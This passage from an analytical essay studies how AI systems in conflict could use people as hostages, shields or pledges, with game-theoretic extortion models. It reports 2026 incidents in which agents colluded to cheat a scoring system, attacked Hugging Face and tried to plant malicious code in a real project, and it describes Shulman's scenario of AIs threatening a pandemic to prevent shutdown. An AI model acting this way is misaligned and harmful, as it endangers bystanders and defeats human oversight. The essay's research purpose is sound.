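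They also found that AI players sometimes reproduce historical events. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War, so in a nuclear crisis they may be repeating what its strategists said.

This evidence weakens the case that today's models are aggressive by nature. It is less reassuring about a war between AIs, because an AI party to a war has aims by definition, and a real war would bring deadlines and fears of a first strike. If an explicit goal is enough to make a cautious model launch an attack, any model with such a goal would endanger bystanders.

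### Bargaining at someone else's expense

In all these games, the people at risk live in the countries that the models represent or attack. There seems to be no published experiment in which AI agents bargain or threaten each other while an outsider suffers the harm. Research on threats usually involves only two parties. In one of the written threats in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), for example, a businessman who wants a city contract threatens the mayor who would award it.

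The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Two agents would divide a prize, and either could choose to fight. Researchers would vary the number of outsiders a fight would kill while keeping the agents' own losses fixed. If the agents fought just as often when a million people would die as when nobody would, they would be giving those people no weight.

### Two real incidents in July 2026

AI agents have already attacked a bystander outside simulations in pursuit of another goal. From 7 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR found that the agents discovered a way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,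 reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to another goal, as Germany did Belgium in 1914, and had no dispute with Hugging Face itself. The incident also shows that agents can form something close to an AI party without anyone planning it. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and one critic considered the company's terms for the investigation too restrictive.

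Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its own tests had attacked real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of the same cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

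*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block cyber misuse, so the figures do not measure how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

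Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. In a war game, a model might launch more readily because it thinks nobody will die, or hold back because it thinks an examiner is watching.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An AI willing to harm only imaginary people could make the same mistake in a war.

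## What makes someone a hostage

An AI that doesn't care about people may kill them incidentally, but it can use them as hostages only if someone else cares about them. Someone is a hostage when four conditions hold. First, a holder can harm them or arrange for them to come to harm. Second, another party, the protector, cares what happens to them. Third, the holder wants the protector to do something or refrain from doing it. Fourth, the hostage's safety depends on whether the protector complies. In the earlier example of the threat to a city's water, the AI demanding chips is the holder and the city's guardian is the protector.

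### When a condition is missing

Suppose the attacker cannot reach the waterworks, so nobody in the city is in danger. The guardian can ignore the threat if it knows this, but otherwise it may fall for the bluff and hand over the chips.

A threat is also useless if nobody cares about the victim, or if the person who cares never hears it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling takes an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, the Duke's deputy, plans to execute a prisoner. He could also torture the man but has no reason to. Then the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, and Angelo threatens to torture her brother unless she sleeps with him. The threat became worth making only once someone who cared could hear it, so the sister would have been better off if Angelo had never learned who she was.

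If nobody makes a demand, people in danger are targets or bystanders rather than hostages. An AI that bombs a power station and kills the people living next to it isn't trying to get anything from anyone who cares about them. An AI also can't hold people hostage with a secret weapon, since nobody can respond to a threat they don't know about. Those people become hostages when the AI reveals the weapon and states its terms.

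Finally, the holder has to promise to spare the hostages if the protector complies. Schelling shows why with a small game, restated here in terms of hostages. If the protector refuses, it gets 5 if the holder does nothing and 1 if the holder carries out the threat. If the protector complies, it gets 4 if the holder keeps its word and 0 if the holder does the harm anyway. The holder gains one unit by breaking its word. Unless something binds the holder to its promise, the protector expects 0 from complying and 1 from refusing, so it refuses. With a binding promise, the protector expects 4 from complying instead of 1 from refusing, so it complies.

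An AI at war might find it hard to promise that it would spare its hostages if its rival gave in. If the hostages were the technicians who kept the rival's power stations running, the AI would still have a reason to kill them after the rival gave in.

### Hostages nobody has captured

The legal definition is narrower. The United Nations' *Focus 2003* (2003) summarises the 1979 convention against hostage-taking, which defines the offence as seizing or detaining someone and threatening to kill, injure or go on detaining them to compel somebody else, such as a state, to act or not act.

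A kidnapper detains people mainly to be able to harm them. A missile gives its owner the same ability from thousands of miles away, and control of a dam's floodgates would give it over the people downstream. Schelling pointed out that a country that gives up its defences makes hostages of its entire population without physically handing anyone over.

Governments can also use people who have simply moved abroad as hostages. Schelling thought that the American troops stationed in Europe, and perhaps even more their wives and children, served this purpose. Their presence made it believable that the United States would join a European war, because it could hardly ignore their deaths. He added that tourists could have a similar effect, so invaders may have to avoid the peak season.

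Nuclear missiles can reach almost everyone on Earth, but that alone doesn't make everyone a hostage. A farmer in a country uninvolved in a dispute becomes one only if someone threatens that country to influence a party that cares about it.

### Threats and shields

The most familiar use of hostages is to extract a concession. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) describes a villain who will kill fifty hostages unless the protector kills the villain's innocent enemy, and a bank robber who will kill a dozen people if anyone interferes. Whether the demand is for an act, as in the first case, or for inaction, as in the second, the holder would do the killing if the protector refused.

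A human shield is a person whose presence deters an attack on something nearby. In Bazargan's example, a villain who wants to murder someone grabs three children, so that a rescuer can stop the murder only by shooting through them. The villain makes no threat and will let the children go if the rescuer holds fire, so if they die, the rescuer will have killed them. An AI could use a city's residents in the same way by putting a data centre among them.

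An AI that threatens its rival has to convince it that it would carry out the threat even if doing so would no longer benefit it. An AI that uses residents as a shield doesn't need to make a credible threat, because the rival's own bomb would kill them.

The shield still works only if the rival cares enough about the people who would die. Suppose that destroying AI A's data centre would gain its rival, B, 8 units of hardware and kill 100,000 residents. B holds back if it values those lives at 10 units, but strikes if it values them at 5. If it gives them no weight, it strikes as readily as if nobody lived there, and the residents die as collateral damage.

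Companies usually build data centres in or near cities for ordinary reasons, such as fast connections to customers. The people living nearby are not shields in the strict sense, because nobody put the data centre there to deter an attack, but a rival that cared about them would still hesitate.

Bazargan argues that none of this works on someone with an absolute rule against doing harm, who would refuse to comply even to prevent something worse. That is convincing when the villain demands a killing, but it seems wrong about shields. An AI with an absolute rule against killing people could never bomb the data centre, which is what A wants. The rule also wouldn't stop the AI from handing over chips to save hostages, since that kills nobody directly.

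### Hostages given to back a promise

People have also given hostages voluntarily, to make a promise believable. Suppose A has drones on a border, and B promises not to attack if A withdraws them. Both would gain if A withdrew the drones and B kept its promise. But B would end up with 50 units by keeping the promise and 70 by breaking it, so A leaves the drones where they are. B can change A's mind by pledging something that it would lose by attacking. A simple model in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) shows that the promise becomes believable if the pledge is worth more to the giver than the gain from cheating, which is 70 − 50 = 20 units here.

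The economist Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasted threats, which a party makes to gain an advantage over a rival, with hostages given to back a promise, which protect an exchange that both sides want. Raub notes that Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, also distinguished a hostage's value to the giver from its value to the receiver.

*The Hostage Problem*, by the economist David Friedman, explains why a good pledge is valuable to the giver and useless to the receiver. Suppose a customer agrees to buy rice and take delivery in a month. If he pays a deposit, the seller is tempted to keep the money and sell the rice to somebody else. If he instead leaves his eldest son with the seller, he has a strong reason to honour the deal, and the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy. However, a pledge that the receiver can use, such as money,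 at least compensates the receiver if the giver cheats.

People fit Friedman's description closely when an AI that values them (B) makes a promise to one that doesn't (A). B could secure its promise by giving A control of a city's water supply. A would gain nothing by cutting off the water, but B would lose a great deal if it broke its word and A did so. Neither AI would need the residents' consent. The residents would be a worse pledge if A still relied on human labour, because A might keep them and put them to work.

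The pledge does not have to be a person. In another of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, who can then use it for blackmail. An AI indifferent to people could give the other party a remote off-switch for some of its own chips as a pledge.

B would also have to convince A that it valued the people it had pledged. Schelling imagines a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court but cannot prove that he doesn't secretly dislike her. He also imagines sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. He sees no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war against Russia, but he isn't sure the Russians would be certain of that.

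Friedman describes a pledge that failed during England's twelfth-century civil war. John Marshal, who was holding Newbury Castle against King Stephen, promised to surrender if no army came to relieve him within three days, and gave Stephen his son William as a hostage. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much John cared, and was himself too soft-hearted to kill William.

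Like Stephen, other holders may be unwilling to carry out their threats. One online summary of Williamson's 1983 article dismisses its argument on the grounds that holders will harm or return hostages according to what suits them at the time. Raub's model avoids this problem by assuming that a giver who cheats always loses the pledge. Two AIs might be able to make the loss automatic with software that neither could override, but then a false alarm could kill the hostages even if neither AI had broken a promise.

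### Populations in nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other's cities even after suffering a surprise attack. Each threatens to do so if attacked, and neither demands a concession. Schelling called this a total exchange of all conceivable hostages, though the hostages go on living at home. The comparison holds only while neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

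Protecting missiles therefore matters more for peace than protecting people. A weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no reason to strike first, because it can't prevent retaliation. A weapon that can destroy enemy missiles is most useful before the enemy fires them. Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker would need if each had an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needed 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. The attacker would need about 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, about 800 against one of 400 and about 2,400 against one of 800. In this simplified model, larger arsenals make a first strike harder.

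Suppose each of two AIs looks after a population that the other could kill. Peace is worth 50 units of hardware to each. A surprise attack would raise the attacker's holdings to 80, but the victim could still kill the attacker's population. An AI that values its population at 40 units expects 80 − 40 = 40 from attacking, which is less than 50, so it keeps the peace. An AI that gives people no weight expects 80, so it attacks.

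If only one AI values people, threats to kill them deter only that one. The other can attack freely because the danger to its own population does not restrain it, but those people could still die if its victim retaliated.

Deterrence can fail even if both AIs value people. If each AI valued all humans equally, an AI that retaliated by killing the attacker's population would also lose 40 units, so each would have reason to doubt that the other would retaliate. Governments with nuclear weapons, by contrast, care far more about their own citizens than about the enemy's, and AIs built by rival states might too.

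Two AIs that were both indifferent to people would have to threaten each other's hardware. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, doubted that even this would work well. Developers constantly create and destroy copies of a model during training, so Shulman expected the resulting aims to put little weight on the survival of any one copy. A group of AIs might accept mutual destruction if a few copies survived in a remote facility with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. Shulman added that such a facility would have to be very large with current technology, or use technology that AIs had yet to develop.

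In the table, A holds the hostages or receives them as a pledge, and B is the AI that A wants to influence. In deterrence, each AI's population is within the other's reach. An AI that needs people for their labour counts as valuing them.

| Use | Only B values people | Only A values people | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threatens people to win a concession | Can work | Fails, because B doesn't mind | Can work, but B may doubt that A would do it | Fails |
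| A uses a city to shield a data centre | B may hold back | B strikes, and A loses people it values | B may hold back, but A puts people it values at risk | B strikes as if the city were empty |
| B pledges people to back its promise | Can work very well | Fails, because B would lose nothing it values | Works only if A would really harm them | Fails |
| Each AI leaves its population exposed to deter attack | Restrains only B | Restrains only A | Can restrain both if each mainly values its own population | Restrains neither |

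### Threatening AI projects instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which targets AI projects instead of populations. A state that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of the AI or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

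The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would find out about the project, then hackers or insiders would secretly spoil the training of its models. If that failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power plants, and then attack them physically. The most severe steps are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against things unrelated to AI.

MAIM would mostly work by disabling a project before its developers could finish it, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on anyone's concern for hostages. The proposal is about states, but the same threat could restrain two AIs that were indifferent to people, as long as each wanted to keep its chips and go on improving. Neither would gain by aiming at cities. But the threat would be weaker against AIs than against states if Shulman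 is right about copies and rebuilding.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep people away from the targets. They suggest building large data centres in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, and developing better cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to bombs. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs everyday services.

Remote sites help most against an attacker that doesn't care about people. If the attacker does care, the people living around a city data centre help shield it, and an AI that moved its data centre out of the city would lose that protection. It might therefore refuse to move unless its rival offered something in return.

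The superpowers faced a similar choice over missile defence. In 1972 they agreed by treaty to limit it, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues favour comparable understandings against fortifying data centres. They argue that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

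Populations would still be hostages under MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as adding to mutual assured destruction, not replacing it. The final step on their escalation ladder could also include threats to cities. Even a cyberattack on a power plant could cut power to nearby homes and hospitals.

### Humanity as hostage or opponent

In his interview with Patel, Shulman also describes a scenario in which AIs threaten people to protect themselves from them. The AIs have secretly taken control of the computers they run on, but they don't have robots yet, and governments could still destroy the server farms. So the AIs design a pathogen that could kill most of humanity, demonstrate that they have it, and demand that governments leave them alone while they build machines that can survive without humans. (People disagree about how deadly a pathogen could be.)

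Patel objected that governments would surely rather lose most of their people than lose power to AI completely. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. In another version, the AIs release a slow-acting disease and give the cure only to those who surrender.

Shulman described this as holding the world hostage, but whether "hostage" is the right word depends on who makes the decision. If humanity is a single party, the AIs are threatening their opponent directly, as a mugger does, and nobody is a hostage. Bazargan similarly distinguishes threats to a person's own interests from threats to third parties.

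In practice, a few governments would decide whether to bomb the server farms. Their decision would determine whether billions of people with no say in it live or die, including people in countries without server farms. These people are hostages to the extent that those governments care about them. A president whom the AIs threaten to assassinate is an opponent under pressure rather than a hostage. In the version with the cure, an adult who is free to surrender is also an opponent, but a child whose parents refuse to surrender is a hostage.

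If a second AI attacked the server farms on humanity's behalf, and the first group of AIs threatened to release the pathogen unless the attack stopped, the second AI would be the protector and everyone alive would be a hostage.

Either way, the promise of good treatment would become less reliable over time. Once the AIs had machines that could keep them running, they would no longer need to hold off an attack on the server farms and would lose their main reason for keeping people alive as hostages.

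### Forests, fisheries and other living things

An ecosystem can be a hostage only if someone values or needs it. Suppose one AI threatens to poison a fishery. The threat could work on another AI that uses the fish to feed a coastal population, or on one that values ocean life for its own sake. If the AI feeding the population finds another source of food, it no longer has a reason to give in to protect the fishery. The AI that values ocean life would still have a reason, especially if some of the species live nowhere else.

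An insect species that nobody has discovered can't be a hostage, although a war could easily wipe it out. The same is true of any ecosystem that matters to neither side.

Living things can also serve as shields or pledges. An AI could put a data centre in a nature reserve to deter attacks by a rival that valued the reserve. An AI that wanted to preserve a rainforest could back a promise to a rival by letting it place firebombs there, to be set off if the promise were broken.

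Forests and fisheries are easy to destroy piece by piece, so an AI system holding a forest hostage could burn a tenth of it to prove the threat is serious and still have the rest to bargain with.

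## Does caring about humans make an AI easier to extort?

Threats to kill people work only on an AI that values or needs them, so an AI built to protect humanity would have a vulnerability that an indifferent rival lacks. If safety researchers succeed in making AI systems care about people, they may also put those systems at a disadvantage in any contest with AIs that don't.

Researchers have published little on this question. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay on whether groups with different values could share the future, attributes this partly to researchers' reluctance to spread their work, since learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

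### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 Paul Christiano wrote a post about whether people could compete with AIs whose aims differ from theirs. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with AI systems that serve them control the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could then divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each ends up with as much influence as the AI, and people keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

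This works only if people can match whatever the AI does, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a human group with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain the group about as much influence. That influence also has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

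The name comes from the mathematics of board games. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. The assumption requires only that both sides had an equally good strategy available from the start. Neither has to watch the other and imitate, unlike the gunfighter one reader of the post pictured, who plans to copy a faster opponent and dies before seeing anything to copy.

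The assumption is plausible for making money, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. But Christiano listed eleven ways it could fail, and two of them involve threats.

One is human fragility. An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, partly so that they can work out what they want and tell it. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, the stock example of a goal worthless to humans, could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. The AI that serves people can't copy this, because its rival needs neither. (Christiano thought that storing people and reviving them later could work in an extreme case, though most people would hate it.)

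The other is what he called value-sensitive bargaining, in which the outcome depends on what the parties want as well as what they own. Suppose 99% of the agents in the world hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the world is worth 100 units, the small group would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat and the majority would lose 99. Giving in would take 49 units from the majority, so it does better to give in if it thinks the chance that the small group will carry out the threat is above 49/99, or about half. The majority can't make the same threat in return, because it would risk 99 units to win at most 1.

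Taylor's argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes the total to be shared is fixed, and here the threat is to destroy that total. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem was.

### The case that concern is a handicap

Together, the two exceptions suggest an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI party that cares about people loses something when they die, and an indifferent one doesn't.
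2. An indifferent party could kill or endanger people cheaply.
3. The caring party would believe a threat to do so.
4. The caring party has no equally good threat to make in return.
5. So the caring party gets worse terms, and over many bargains AIs that care about people lose influence to AIs that don't.

Caring about people does mean losing something when they die, but an indifferent AI that still needs their labour shares some of this weakness.

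How easily an AI could kill people depends on the method. RAND's researchers thought that killing everyone would be very hard, but a threat only has to endanger enough people to matter to the other side, and cutting off one city's water is much easier than causing a pandemic. An AI could also threaten the AI systems that people rely on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of hacking a system to limit its resources, and warns that if cyberattack skills improve faster than defences, such extortion could become cheaper, more common and harder to detect.

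The other two premises, about belief and about threats in return, are less certain, but part of the handicap doesn't depend on them.

### Worse terms without a threat

In the earlier example, two equally strong AIs compete for 100 units of hardware, and each expects 40 from war. Suppose the war would also kill everyone, A does not care about people, and B values their lives at 40 units. B now expects 40 − 40 = 0 from fighting, so it would accept any share above 0. A still insists on at least 40.

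This makes peace easier to reach. A's share can now be between 40 and 100, whereas before it had to be between 40 and 60. The two sides can also be more overconfident without fighting. When neither cared about people, no split satisfied both if each put its own chance of winning above 60%. That threshold is now 80%.

But B gets less, even though A has threatened nobody. If the two AIs meet halfway between their limits, A receives 70 units and B receives 30, when each would otherwise have received 50. As Forethought notes, the result of any bargain depends heavily on what would happen without one, and for B that has become much worse.

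If *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> are the losses that each AI would suffer from people's deaths, and neither is more than 40, then meeting halfway gives

A's share = 50 + (*h*<sub>B</sub> − *h*<sub>A</sub>)/2.

Only the difference between the two AIs' losses affects the split. If both AIs valued people at 40, they would again divide the hardware evenly. If A did not care about people but would lose 30 units of production without its human workers, it would get 55 units instead of 70. A would therefore gain bargaining power over B as it became less dependent on human workers.

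B would do better by seeming not to care, since it could then hold out for 50 units with everyone still alive. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of extreme suffering, lists the ability to misrepresent one's values as a factor that affects extortion. However, hiding one's values creates the kind of private information that Fearon blamed for wars.

Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B values people at 40 units and a 40% chance that B values them at only 10. In the second case, B expects 30 from war and will refuse anything less. If A asks for 70 units, B will accept in either case. If A asks for nearly all 100, B will accept in the first case and fight in the second, so A expects about 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. Since 76 is more than 70, A would make the larger demand, despite a 40% chance of a war that kills everyone. B's concern for people makes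 peace more likely only if A knows roughly how strong that concern is.

### What a threat adds

Now suppose the two AIs are at peace, and A can kill the people B values without starting a war. A demands hardware in return for sparing them. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A would carry out the threat after a refusal, refusing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 = 20 units. B does better to hand over any hardware worth less than that. More generally, the most B will give up is the chance that A would carry out the threat multiplied by the value B places on the people.

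| Chance that A carries out the threat | Most that B pays if it values people at 10 | If it values them at 40 | If it values them at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 100% | 10 | 40 | 80 |

If A demands 15 units, B saves 5 on average by paying. Suppose carrying out the threat uses up 5 units of A's own resources. A then loses 2.5 units on average when B refuses and gains 15 when B pays, so the threat is worth making if the chance of B paying is above 2.5/17.5, or about 14%. Threats are tempting partly because, unlike a promise of payment, a threat doesn't have to be carried out if it works.

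This is extortion in the strict sense, because A has no use for the deaths. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. The essay adds that those with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

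However, giving in doesn't put the people out of A's reach, so A could threaten them again. If B expects two more demands of 15 units each, giving in would lose it 45 units in total. That is more than the lives are worth to B, so it does better to refuse the first demand.

### Why carry out a threat that has already failed?

The calculation assumed that A would carry out its threat half the time. But once B has refused, killing people would lose A 5 units and gain it nothing. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are generally implausible for this reason and described four main ways to make them credible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what the rational choice would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler's threats were credible because he actually was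 irrational.

An AI could commit itself in advance to carrying out a threat. It could install software that poisons a reservoir unless payment arrives by noon, then give up the ability to switch the software off. Or it could deposit 10 units of hardware with a third party, which keeps them if the AI backs down. The AI would then lose 10 units by backing down and only 5 by carrying out the threat. Without such an arrangement, an AI that follows causal decision theory, which judges each act only by what the act will cause, would back down. Baumann suggests that others might ignore such an AI's threats.

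Another reason to carry out a threat is to make future rivals more likely to give in. Suppose that doing so makes each future rival 20 percentage points more likely to hand over 15 units. That is worth 3 units per rival to A, enough to justify going ahead if it expects to meet two more rivals, but not if it expects only one. An AI with only one opponent left would not have this reason. Reputation can also hurt a threatener, because other parties may refuse to trade with it or may join forces against it. Baumann expects these effects to be bad for the threatener in most cases, but is far from certain.

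How well the two AIs can predict each other also matters, though it's hard to tell which side benefits. If each could read the other's code, A might see that B would refuse, and so make no threat. But B might equally see that A had committed to carrying out its threat, and give in. Baumann finds no obvious solution even in this simple case. If only one AI can predict the other, the one that can't may have the advantage, because it can commit itself and rely on its opponent to notice. An AI that people had made easy to inspect might therefore be hard to extort, provided its code showed that it would refuse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also points out that the ability to make commitments helps those who resist threats as well as those who make them.

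A threat can be weaker if it can only be carried out later. In one of Baumann's examples, an AI tells an engineer to connect it to the internet. It threatens that if the engineer refuses, it will look for another way to take over the world and kill the engineer once it has succeeded. By then it would have no reason to carry out the threat. The engineer may also be able to destroy the AI first, in which case the threat fails completely.

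Dead hostages are useless for bargaining, but that protects people only if the holder has to kill all of them at once. Suppose A kills a quarter of the people B values. B loses 10 units and still has 30 to lose. If B is now certain that A would kill the rest, it will give up as much as 30 units to save them. Before the killings, when it doubted the threat, it would have given up only 20. A could do this more easily by cutting off water city by city than by spreading an infectious disease, which it couldn't reliably stop after the first quarter.

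### What the caring AI can threaten in return

Christiano noted that an AI's values depend on complicated infrastructure, which might be a greater liability than humanity's dependence on ecosystems. The damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf suggests this is a serious possibility.

But an AI that cares about people also runs on machines, so a rival can threaten both. Suppose A and B each have 50 units of hardware, 30 of them exposed to attack, and each believes the other would carry out a threat half the time. Only B cares about people, and it values their safety as much as 40 units of hardware. B can demand up to 15 units for sparing A's hardware. A can demand up to 15 for sparing B's hardware and up to 20 more for sparing the people, which puts it 20 ahead. They would be even, at up to 25 units each, if B buried all but 10 units of its hardware while all 50 of A's were exposed.

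People might be less vulnerable than an AI in one extreme case. If somebody disabled every computer on Earth, some people would probably survive with their values intact, while an AI's aims might be lost with its hardware. People could threaten to do this as a last resort, but a rival might not believe them, because most people depend on food and water systems that would fail along with the computers.

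The prospect of retaliation can also make a threat less attractive. Baumann imagines that Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Bob then gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, while she still stands to gain only $1,000 if he gives in.

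The same applies to A's demand for 15 units. The table assumes that A would still carry out its threat half the time after a refusal, that B could destroy 20 units of A's hardware in response, and that two allies who also value people could destroy 10 units each.

| Who would retaliate | What A loses by carrying out the threat | Chance of B paying that makes the threat worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 units | Above 14% |
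| B alone | 25 units | Above 45% |
| B and two allies | 45 units | Above 60% |

Heavy retaliation should also make B doubt that A would really go ahead, which lowers the sum B is willing to pay.

However, B's retaliation has the same weakness as A's threat, since destroying A's hardware won't bring back the people A has killed. Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, but this observation is about people and may not apply to AIs. If A used living people to shield its data centres, B's concern for humans, which exposed it to the threat, would also stop it from punishing A.

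Allies help only if they act together. If several AIs value the same people, each may leave it to another to meet A's demands or punish A. Persuading more AIs to care about people could add defenders, but it would also give an extortionist more AIs to make demands of.

### When the caring side is stronger

Christiano's main answer to threats from a small minority was that a large majority can stop the minority instead of copying it. If people and their AIs hold 99% of the world's resources, they can look for the weapon that whoever holds the other 1% is building and seize it. States already deal with most would-be extortionists this way.

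This depends on finding the weapon in time. One reader thought that with today's technology, which favours attackers, a hidden group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a good chance of winning with a surprise attack. People in another discussion raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. One commenter guessed there was a 40% chance that triggering something like this was physically possible, in which case even a very small group anywhere in the universe might be able to threaten everyone.

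Another reader wondered how people would come to control 99% of the resources. That reader usually worried about scenarios in which nobody had solved alignment and unaligned AIs took most of the resources. In the example with A and B, neither side is a majority, and B can't stop A by force without starting the war it wants to avoid.

### Do good values lose in the long run?

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to work with. Several readers thought his own list supported the opposite conclusion. The most persistent critic was Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years.

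Wei Dai and Christiano never settled whether an AI that defers to people's present wishes can compete with one that plans far ahead for itself. Dai doubted it. He gave the example of someone playing chess against a superhuman AI, who may see that the AI is getting better positions but can't do much about it without handing every move to another AI that plays only to win. Christiano replied that people would want their AI to gather resources and keep those resources under human control, and that the AI could use all its skill to do so.

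Wei Dai also raised cases closer to extortion. An unaligned AI might deliberately choose methods that a caring rival couldn't bear to use, such as running large numbers of simulated minds that suffer. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. Wei Dai pointed out that some people want everyone dead in order to end suffering, and might build AIs that share this aim. Christiano agreed that those who want an empty universe have an advantage. An AI with that aim could credibly threaten to kill everyone, but giving in would be pointless if it planned to kill everyone anyway.

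In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked more generally whether good values can survive competition. He thought people would be unable to compete with AI as workers, but that their values might still compete if capable AIs acted on them. He compared this to parents hiring a security guard, who acts on their concern for their children so that the children don't have to be strong. But an intruder can still threaten the children, and Carlsmith listed the need to protect frail biological humans among the possible disadvantages of good values, along with refusing to lie or steal and stopping to reflect while less cautious rivals press ahead.

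Carlsmith distinguished these disadvantages from contests such as arms races, which leave every side worse off. He was optimistic that AIs could avoid many such contests by coordinating, since all of them would gain. A disadvantage that benefits the other side is harder to negotiate away. His most worrying example was a "locust" value system, whose only goals are growth and consumption. An AI with these values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody could talk it out of this because burning resources is one of its goals.

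Extortion falls between the two. Carrying out threats destroys value, so Baumann expects most agents to favour measures against threats, as long as they don't know whether they will make or receive them. But A knows that nobody can threaten it through people it doesn't value, so it has little reason to accept a ban on threatening people unless the ban also protects something of its own, such as its data centres. Forethought doubts more generally that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

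Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, even though whoever enforced that restraint might become a tyrant. One commenter was less worried about locusts and put the chance that space would favour defenders at about 80%. When an audience member asked whether the assumption's failures might also hurt bad agents, Carlsmith admitted that he had been free to choose the rival. A bad value system that also had vulnerable beings to protect would have no advantage in that respect.

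The size of the handicap therefore depends on the opponent. Caring about people could be a severe disadvantage against an AI that needs nothing alive and has well-protected hardware. The disadvantage would be much smaller against an AI that still relied on human workers or had badly exposed hardware. Nobody has measured these effects in real systems, and their sizes in the example depend entirely on the numbers chosen.

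### An AI that only obeys

An AI could serve people without valuing them, by doing whatever its principals tell it to. Threatening people would have no direct effect on it, but A could threaten the principals instead. If a government values its citizens at 40 units and thinks there is a 50% chance that A would kill them if refused, it will order its AI to hand over up to 20 units. An AI that itself valued the citizens at 40 units would hand over the same amount.

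The obedient AI protects only those its principals care about. If the same government values the people of a distant country at 2 units, A can get at most 1 unit by threatening them. These people make poor hostages, but the government's AI would also do little to keep them out of a war.

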